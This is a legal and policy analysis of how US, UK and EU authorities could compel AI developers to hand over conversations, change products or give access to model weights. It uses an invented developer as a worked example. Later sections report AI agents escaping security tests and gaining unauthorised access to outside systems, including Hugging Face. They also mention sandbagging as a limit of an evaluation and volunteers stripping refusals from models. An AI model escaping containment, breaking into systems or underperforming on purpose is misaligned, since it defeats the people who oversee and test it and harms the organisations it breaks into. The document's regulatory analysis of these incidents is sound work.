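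The government could also argue that a foreign agent with a Larkfield account "uses" Larkfield's servers. FISA's wording might support this, but the application has to describe the information the government wants, and a judge would probably ask what the weights could reveal about the agent that the account's records could not. Searching Larkfield as the target would require probable cause that the company itself was a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary private developer would not meet that test, though an American subsidiary that a foreign government directed and controlled could. According to ODNI, the parts of FISA that require probable cause had about 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them Americans.

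### Yahoo's refusal

Yahoo's refusal to comply with surveillance directives is the best documented. The company received the directives in 2007 under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. It refused to comply, and in November the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches because no judge had approved a warrant for each customer. The court ordered the company to comply in April 2008 and then refused to suspend the order while Yahoo appealed.

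The government asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 for each day it held out, doubling the rate every week. A flat fine of that size would have been a nuisance for a company with billions in revenue, but the doubling made it impossible to wait for the appeal. The first week would have cost 7 × $250,000 = $1.75 million, and the running total after *n* weeks would have been

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1).

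That comes to about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight, more than Yahoo's profit for 2008. Yahoo began complying in May.

The appeals court ruled against Yahoo on 22 August 2008. The judges held that the government did not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and that its internal safeguards, some of which Yahoo's lawyers could not see, made the searches reasonable. The judges did let Yahoo assert its customers' rights, which also helps an AI developer that wants to resist a directive for its users' conversations.

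The appeals court published a censored version of its opinion in January 2009 without naming the company. The New York Times identified it as Yahoo in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had leaked documents about the programme. Officials unsealed about 1,500 pages of records from the case in September 2014, nearly seven years after the government went to court.

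A developer fighting a directive for its weights would have a better case than Yahoo did. Yahoo had to persuade judges that a surveillance programme Congress had approved was constitutionally unreasonable. The developer could argue more simply that the statute does not cover model weights. The company in the 2022 case won with a similar argument about the definition of a provider.

### After the April 2026 expiry date

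Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then by several more weeks, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but could not agree on a longer renewal. The section lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008. By 4 December Congress had still not restored it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an explainer from the online community anoni.net.

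The collection has continued anyway. The surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing authorisations and directives in force until they expire, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that providers remain protected from lawsuits, can still challenge directives, and still face contempt if they disobey a court order. The precedent is Yahoo's case, which the surveillance court decided two months after the Protect America Act expired. The court held that directives issued before the expiry still bound the company, and the appeals court affirmed the result without discussing this point. In *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail in the end,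 though some lawmakers feared that companies might stop cooperating while judges considered them.

The law preserves directives already issued, so a developer that received its first one after 12 June could also argue that no statute authorises it. The government would answer that the March authorisation is still in force and allows new directives. Nobody has publicly tested the question. Officials have tried to avoid similar doubts by renewing directives before the law expired, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*.

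Once the certification ends, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could direct the intelligence agencies' own collection, but it would be a weak basis for making an unwilling company help, because the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills by executive order.

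Supporters of the law want to renew it before the new Congress takes office in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would make little difference to what a developer has to hand over. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could exempt some of the cloud companies that the 2024 change brought in, but probably not a developer that sells hosted access.

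### Estimating what stays secret

There is little public data on how often the government compels AI developers. ODNI publishes the number of Section 702 targets and the number of NSLs, but not how many companies received directives or which ones. Companies may publish their own figures only in broad ranges. One option is to report all national security demands received over six months as a single total, in bands of 250 starting with 0 to 249. If five AI developers each reported the lowest band, their combined total could be anything from 0 to 1,245.

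Orders for new products are even harder to track. In the reports that count FISA orders separately from NSLs, a company must leave out the first order for a new product or service until 540 days after receiving it. If a developer received the first directive for a new chatbot on 1 June 2026, it could not count that directive until late November 2027, by which time it might have replaced the model several times.

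Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that the government has secretly compelled a developer to hand over weights, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now. If nobody has heard anything, the estimate should fall only slightly:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8.2%.

If the government uses a power almost openly, the chance that the public would have heard about it might be 95%, and the same silence would reduce the estimate to about 0.6%. These inputs are invented, but the gap between the results shows why a list of known cases will overstate the share of compulsion that happens through visible tools such as export letters and contract threats.

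The secrecy is incomplete. Members of the intelligence committees see more than the public does, and some give hints. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the business records law, two years before Snowden's documents revealed the bulk collection of phone records. Published court opinions also help, but they arrive late. The 2024 law gave officials 180 days to review important surveillance court opinions for release. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for the March 2026 opinion passed in September without publication. The opinion was still secret in early December.

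## Warrants and orders to change a product: Lavabit and Apple

Prosecutors can demand a company's secrets in an ordinary criminal case, without an intelligence law. In 2013 they obtained a file containing the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small Texas email service that sold itself on privacy. The whole company depended on those keys. Lavabit's fight over them is the closest American precedent for a court order to hand over model weights, although the appeals court left the main question open.

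### The Lavabit keys

Lavabit encrypted email on its servers and the traffic between those servers and its users. It encrypted the traffic with a standard method that uses pairs of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. According to Judge Steven Agee's 2014 appeals court opinion in *In re Under Seal*, Lavabit used the same five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, for all of its more than 400,000 users. A private key that unlocked one user's traffic therefore unlocked everyone's. Its holder could also impersonate Lavabit's servers and, in some circumstances, decrypt old traffic.

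The FBI wanted information about one Lavabit user, almost certainly Edward Snowden, whose email address officials failed to black out in a document they released in 2016. On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised a device to record whom the user wrote to, when and from where, but not the content of the messages. The statute behind the order requires providers to give all the information and technical help "necessary" to install the device, much as the surveillance law does for a FISA directive. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, told agents the same day that he would not defeat his own system. Two weeks later he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it when the order's sixty days ended, or to deliver it daily for another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and could not check his work.

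Prosecutors obtained a warrant for the keys on 16 July. Levison let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the agents could not pick out their target's encrypted traffic. On 1 August Judge Claude Hilton refused to cancel the warrant. He accepted that the keys would let the government read every user's traffic, but thought it reasonable that the government would collect only the target's. Levison responded with eleven pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. Hilton imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day from 5 August, and Levison gave up the keys two days later. He also shut Lavabit down because he believed he could no longer call it secure, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*.

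On appeal in *In re Under Seal*, Lavabit argued that neither the device statute nor the warrant statute reached private keys, and that the Fourth Amendment forbade seizing them. The government replied that the device could not work without the keys. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the penalty in April 2014 without resolving the dispute. Lavabit had never told the trial judge that the device statute did not cover keys, so the appeals court would not consider that argument. Levison, who had no lawyer at the hearing, had objected to the device order in only one sentence, which Judge Agee called a "vague statement of personal preference". The device order was enough to support the penalty, so the court did not examine the warrant either.

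A developer therefore has to raise every legal objection at the first hearing, possibly within days of receiving a secret order, or it may lose the right to raise them.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

Like Lavabit's keys, a weight file is a secret the business depends on, and anyone with a copy can do far more than one investigation requires. A judge could also follow Hilton's reasoning and trust officials to use the model only as evidence.

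But the FBI had a much stronger case for needing Lavabit's keys than prosecutors would have for needing a model's weights. Without the keys, it had to rely on a hostile owner to collect the data. A developer that sells hosted access can hand over a suspect's conversations and keep the weights, as it could under a FISA directive. Prosecutors might still distrust the developer, but they could check its logs without running the model themselves.

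Handing over weights also does longer-lasting harm than handing over keys. Lavabit could have replaced its keys, and when it closed, the FBI was left with keys to a service nobody used. If Larkfield, the invented developer, closed the day after officials copied its weights, the officials would still have a working model. The FBI also had little use for Lavabit's keys outside that investigation, while many agencies would like a frontier model. A promise not to use the copy for anything else would therefore protect Larkfield less than it would have protected Lavabit, and a judge should want further safeguards.

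### Weights as evidence

The weights themselves could be evidence. For example, prosecutors might suspect that Larkfield trained its model on records stolen from a hospital, and that the model can recite them. Or the model might have broken into another company's network during a test, and investigators might want to know why.

To get a search warrant, agents must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place, and must describe what they want to take. The owner need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent protest. Agents arrive with the warrant in hand, so the company usually has to challenge it after the search. Federal rules also let agents copy storage media and examine the contents later. In the hospital case, prosecutors could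 make a good argument for taking the weights, because the stolen records may be recoverable from them. In the hacking case, logs and training records would probably explain more than the weights would. A warrant could still cover the weights, because they don't have to be the best evidence, but Larkfield could offer the logs and records instead.

A grand jury subpoena is easier to get, because prosecutors issue it in the grand jury's name without showing probable cause. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects on grounds of relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. A judge can also cancel a subpoena that is "unreasonable or oppressive". Copying a file takes little work, so Larkfield would have to argue that the burden lies in the risk of a leak. To appeal, Larkfield would usually have to disobey the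 subpoena and be held in contempt first, as Lavabit was. Unlike Lavabit's owner during his case, it could normally tell the public about the subpoena.

Trade-secret law does not block any of these demands, because American courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets. Courts do impose conditions on how people handle the secrets. In software lawsuits, experts often read source code on an offline computer that the owner controls, and the same method would suit model weights. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in 2024, when lawyers for The New York Times searched its training data on machines OpenAI supplied.

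The limits on what officials can do with a copy are weak. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority, but it says little about an agency using them internally. Since 2001, an exception to grand jury secrecy has let prosecutors pass foreign intelligence to defence and intelligence officials for their official duties. Prosecutors might stretch that exception to cover a model that hostile spies had tried to steal. In *United States v. Ganias*, Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives in 2003 and kept files that their warrant did not cover. The government searched those files for a tax case in 2006. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York found this unconstitutional, but in 2016 the full court ruled for the government because agents had acted in good faith, and left the constitutional question undecided.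 A developer would therefore do better to get conditions on the use of its model before anyone copies the file.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents, objects and testimony without going to a judge first. A company may ask the commission to cancel a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission must ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company faces a penalty only if it disobeys the court. Judges mostly check that the investigation is within the agency's authority and that the demand is clear and reasonably relevant. Agencies usually pass this test, which comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950).

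The FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after the companies disclosed that unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than fifty pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation had begun in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives. The spokesperson told Curi (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding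 AI safety probe*).

Those reports don't mention weights, and the FTC has less reason than prosecutors in the hospital case to want them. The natural evidence of whether a company misled customers about safety is its test results and internal messages. The agency could ask to run an old version of the model, but hosted access would be enough for that. If the FTC demanded the weights file, it would also have to justify why it needed to keep the file.

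The investigation could still change the product. Anthropic warned investors that it might lead to significant costs and changes to model design. The FTC has leverage because a company can settle by accepting conditions that the agency would have struggled to win in court. Several settlements since 2019 have required companies to delete algorithms or models built on improperly obtained data, which is closer to blocking a model than to compelling access to it.

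### Apple and the All Writs Act

Prosecutors have also tried to make a company build something for them, relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that made a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered whether the company was closely enough connected to the case, whether the burden on it was reasonable and whether the government needed its help.

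In October 2015 the Justice Department asked James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, to order Apple to bypass the lock on a drug dealer's iPhone. Apple had helped with about seventy older phones, but this time Orenstein asked whether the law allowed such an order, and Apple objected. He refused the government's request on 29 February 2016. Congress had debated such duties for years without imposing them on companies like Apple, and Orenstein did not think courts could use the All Writs Act, a law for filling gaps, to impose what Congress had chosen to leave out. He also worried that the government's reading of the act would let courts force almost any company to help investigators.

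A California magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, had ruled the other way on 16 February. After a couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, the FBI wanted to open one attacker's work phone. Pym ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone erasing itself after ten wrong passcodes and let agents try passcodes rapidly by computer. Apple estimated that six to ten engineers would need two to four weeks to do this. It argued that the act did not give the court this power, that the order would compel speech because computer code is expression, and that other governments would demand the same tool. The Justice Department answered that the software would work on only one phone, that Apple could keep it on its own premises, and that the effort was small for such a rich company.

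No higher court resolved the disagreement between the two magistrates. The day before the California hearing in March, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew its request. It appealed Orenstein's decision but dropped that case too, in April, when someone supplied the passcode.

An AI developer ordered to remove a model's refusals would find Orenstein's reasoning more useful than Apple's estimate of engineering time. Volunteers with modest computing power have stripped refusals from published models, so the developer would struggle to show that the work was a crushing burden. It would have to argue that Congress never authorised such an order. A government with a choice of statutes would probably rely on the Defense Production Act instead, since that law does mention requiring companies to accept contracts.

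### Britain's secret notices to Apple

British ministers have an express power over how a product works. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption it has applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve it. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

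The operator must obey the notice and must not reveal its existence without the Home Secretary's permission. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires ministers to consult the operator first and to consider cost, technical feasibility and the number of users. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it. The government contributes to the operator's costs and enforces the duty by asking a court for an injunction. An operator can ask for a review and need not comply with the disputed parts in the meantime, but since 2024 it may not make changes during the review that would reduce its existing ability to help.

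In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. With the setting on, the keys to most of a user's stored data exist only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a warrant. The notice reportedly applied to users worldwide, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Later that month Apple began withdrawing the setting from British users. The withdrawal gave the government what it wanted in Britain without a back door, but it could not have satisfied a worldwide notice.

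The American government objected strongly. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its mandate. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a second notice in September covering only British users, and two senior British figures told the newspaper that the American government had stopped pressing. American pressure seems to have protected Americans, and a foreign developer's home government has little reason to ask for more than that for its own citizens.

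Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. A separate claim by Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals continued throughout.

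On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, ending almost two years of official refusal to say so. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) recounts that the government said it had investigated press reports citing Home Office sources and had not identified any source, but gave no details of the investigation. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, and concluded that confirmation would tell adversaries nothing new. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) also records a complaint from two members of the US Congress that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress. A gag order can thus restrict which parts of its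 own government a company may turn to.

The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the act can regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a government spokesperson says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies. The setting was still unavailable to new British users on 21 November. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off, but has set no deadline.

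### Whether a notice could bind an AI developer

A notice can go only to a postal or telecommunications operator, but British law defines telecommunications operators very broadly. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, which contains the act's definitions, covers anyone who offers people in the United Kingdom a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A communication can be data of any kind and can pass between a person and a thing. A chatbot that stores conversations easily fits this definition, so a developer that sells hosted access in Britain would probably count as an operator.

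Such a notice would give the government access to conversations and hardly anything else. It could require the developer to keep prompts readable, which would prevent the developer from offering a chatbot whose logs only the user could decrypt. But the obligations have to serve future warrants for communications or related data, so they do not extend to delivering weights or removing a model's refusals.

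Two related powers come closer to reaching weights. An equipment interference warrant, which authorises hacking, can cover "any other information" on a target's machines as well as messages, and this could include weights. Ministers would need a ground such as national security or serious crime, and a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Ministers could also require a telecommunications operator to help, but section 255 does not let them enforce a capability notice for this kind of warrant in court against a company outside the country.

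The other power is the national security notice, under section 252. It can make an operator in the United Kingdom provide services or facilities that help an intelligence agency do its work more effectively. Read literally, this could include priority use of a model on the agency's own terms, which is more than any American statute clearly offers for intelligence work. But a notice's main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant, according to *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*. Developers could also argue that Parliament was thinking of phone networks. There is no public example of either power being used to obtain a model.

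### Weights in another country

A developer may keep its weights on servers in several countries, but the servers' location matters little under American law. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. It won on appeal, but Congress settled the matter with the CLOUD Act of 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires a provider to hand over customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. American prosecutors with a suitable warrant could therefore obtain a model that a customer keeps with an American cloud company, even on a server in Finland.

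The CLOUD Act does not cover a developer's own weights, because they are not a customer's data. But courts apply the same test of control to an ordinary subpoena for a company's files. In the early 1980s a federal court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, $1.825 million in all, for delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches, although the bank argued that local secrecy law forbade producing them. If Larkfield's engineers in California can download the weights from Norway, Larkfield controls them, and a judge can order it to produce them. This is less certain if an independent Norwegian partner holds the only copy. Courts then ask whether Larkfield has a legal right to the weights, and some also ask whether it could get them in practice.

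The act also allows agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and forbids Britain to target Americans' data, which is why Gabbard's lawyers examined whether the Apple notice had breached the agreement. These agreements cover evidence of serious crime, and Britain could not use them to obtain an American developer's own model.

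The state where the servers are located doesn't need to establish control over the parent company, because its police can enter the building, take the machines and give orders to the staff. But Larkfield can encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key in its home country, which makes a seized disk useless. The chips have to compute on unencrypted numbers, however, so the weights are exposed at some point while the model runs. Some newer processors decrypt data only inside a protected area, which makes copying harder even for someone with physical access to the machine. If Larkfield has warning of a raid, it can also withdraw the key from abroad and shut the model down. The host state would have a better chance of getting the weights with a secret order to a local engineer who already has access.

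Larkfield's home government might forbid the transfer, using an export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The company would then have to disobey one of the two governments. Most developers have more staff and assets at home, so the home state would usually prevail, but a host state could still seize the data centre or cut off its power.

Companies and states can settle some of this beforehand by choosing who runs the servers. Apple stores iCloud data for mainland China inside the country under a Chinese operator, so a demand for that data is a domestic matter. Estonia did the opposite in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups of state records in a data centre there that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. A developer would need its own government to negotiate similar protection for weights. A host state that hopes to use the servers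 has little reason to agree, unless the developer can credibly build elsewhere.

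## The European Union's power to inspect AI models

The European Union can demand access to a model sold in Europe even if the developer keeps its weights, chips and staff elsewhere. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, which include large language models, can do many different tasks well and be built into other companies' products. Developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale hacking or a loss of human control.

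The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. It gained the power to compel companies on 2 August 2026. Until then it relied on cooperation. Earlier that year, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said requests for information and, "where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory from August. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still calls talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

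### Documents first

The European Commission starts by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets it ask a developer for the technical documentation the developer must already keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can make the request without a judge's approval, a declared emergency or a suspected breach.

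A lawyer could argue that a weight file is "information" the Commission can demand under Article 91. The argument would probably fail, because a separate article covers access to the model itself and sets its own conditions.

### Access to the model

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, typically after a formal alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model.

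Weights appear in the rules the Commission adopted to apply that sentence, though not in the sentence itself. Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include APIs, source code, "access to model weights", the servers that host the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Each decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

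Two trade associations opposed this list when it was in draft. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents internet and computer companies, argued that implementing rules cannot go beyond the Act they implement, and that access deeper than an API should be a last resort. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted weights removed from the list. It wrote that regulators in other contexts insist that developers guard their weights closely, and that governments with weaker security or worse intentions would copy the European demand. It also noted that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets developers instead offer evaluators API access, testing on company premises or secure hardware.

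Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued the opposite for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His best example was a test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator, which warned that its methods could not rule out sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. The example supports deeper access than an API gives, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors need the weights, since by Uuk's own account METR lacked the model's internal reasoning. It does not show that inspectors need to take away a copy of the weights.

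The regulation doesn't settle whether inspectors could take a copy of the weights, which is the important question for a developer. The Commission's lawyers could argue that inspectors with employee-level access can copy the file because some of the developer's employees can. They could add that the regulation forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and that an interface that blocks copying may be such a constraint if the inspectors' own tools will not run on the company's machines. The developer would reply that the regulation grants access to weights but has no provision on delivering them, and that Article 92 itself separates supplying information from providing access. It would also cite Article 78, which lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary. The developer probably has the better argument so long as it offers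 a workable room with enough chips for inspectors to do their tests.

One provision would make copying hard to detect. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that record the inspectors' activity, because a company that sees the tests could adapt its model to pass them. The draft referred to disabling and removing "any logging measures". After both associations complained, the final version allows this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but a developer could still be left without records of the inspection.

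### Inspectors and their duties

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. About 40 of its 140 employees dealt with AI safety in 2026, according to an answer by Virkkunen reported by Agence Europe. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, thought the pool of outsiders able to evaluate frontier models was even smaller. The Commission may appoint such outsiders to evaluate models for it, including members of the Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts are mostly academics, according to the Commission. The panel includes nationals of the United States, Canada and China as well as Europeans.

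An expert must declare financial and other interests, and the Commission must consider any contract the expert had with a developer in the previous twelve months. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. Officials and experts are bound to secrecy, and Article 78 requires them to protect what they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. However, once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, that company's outside lawyers and technical advisers can read unredacted documents on the file, possibly including a competitor's, unless the Commission decides disclosure would do the owner too much harm.

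Officials must observe secrecy, but none of these articles prohibits the developer from disclosing a demand, so it can announce one the day it arrives.

The Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance or study a risk, and the Act does not apply to military or national security uses. So a defence ministry could not lawfully obtain a model for its own work through the AI Office.

### Measures, fines and courts

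Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a company comply with its basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore has to inspect a model before ordering the company to make it safer, which gives it a reason to seek access that it might not otherwise need. The company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

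Those measures could include retraining, which American officials would struggle to compel under the Defense Production Act. But the developer keeps the retrained model, and the Commission can ask only for changes that reduce risk.

A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. (Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for refused access, but the article has one cap for every offence.) The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company that complies receives no fee or compensation.

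Courts usually overcome resistance with daily penalties, as in the Lavabit and Yahoo cases. The Commission may not have that option. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", but it does not say when the Commission can impose one or how large it can be. Uuk asked for these details to be added, but the final regulation omits them. A developer could conceivably accept one fine to keep its weights private, although the Commission could then request that it withdraw the model from sale.

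Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer in writing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision, but under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not suspend the order, so the developer would quickly need a separate interim ruling to suspend it. Facebook won a partial interim ruling in 2020 against a competition request for internal documents. The court's president let the Commission see sensitive personal papers only in a virtual data room, with Facebook's lawyers present. Facebook lost the main case in 2023. A judge could adapt the data room arrangement to weights.

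### The escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. The Commission could not yet compel either company to explain. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A spokesman said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The Commission did not name the recipients.

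Both OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent each company a request, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. In October, Virkkunen said in general terms that the requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

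On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

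### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has jurisdiction over these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" at that stage, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows. Both companies were testing, so if the exclusion applies, the Commission has no breach to punish and no model to evaluate, however serious the hacking was.

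The Commission has a weak argument that the exclusion does not apply, because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and an agent inside another company's network is in the real world. That phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and these trials left the laboratory by accident. A stronger argument is that some duties begin before release. By the Commission's own account, a developer has to report a model with systemic risk while still building it, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply until launch. Once a company sells a model in Europe, it also has to show that it assessed the model's risks properly, including whatever went wrong in testing. Bloomberg's sources described the possible charge in similar terms, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

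The answers work best for a model now on sale. The exclusion is much harder to overcome for a model that a developer uses only inside its own offices in California. The Act's coverage is therefore least secure for the unreleased models that a government might most want to see.

### What the Commission could order next

The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its other powers, including ordering access, before it opens a formal investigation. The Commission has already judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. If it also finds their replies to the formal requests insufficient, it can consult the Board and order access.

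Officials want to know how the agents got out, so access to the test environments and their logs would probably be most useful. The developers could supply records of the tests under Article 91. To learn whether a model would try again, evaluators could rerun the tests through an API or on the company's machines, ideally with a version that lacks its usual safeguards. Access to the weights would help them look for the cause inside the model, which is as much research as inspection, but keeping a copy in Brussels would add little to any of this work.

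The Commission could also temporarily block a model from the European market if a preliminary review found an infringement with an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation allows these interim measures only before proceedings open, a limit Uuk called arbitrary. If the Commission opened a formal case in December, it could no longer use them and would be left with the slower request for withdrawal under Article 93.

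### Refusing from abroad

The AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model in the EU. Officials can approach the representative for documents and access. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office. The fines in Article 101 apply only to the developer, so after a resignation the Commission is left with a claim against a company outside the EU.

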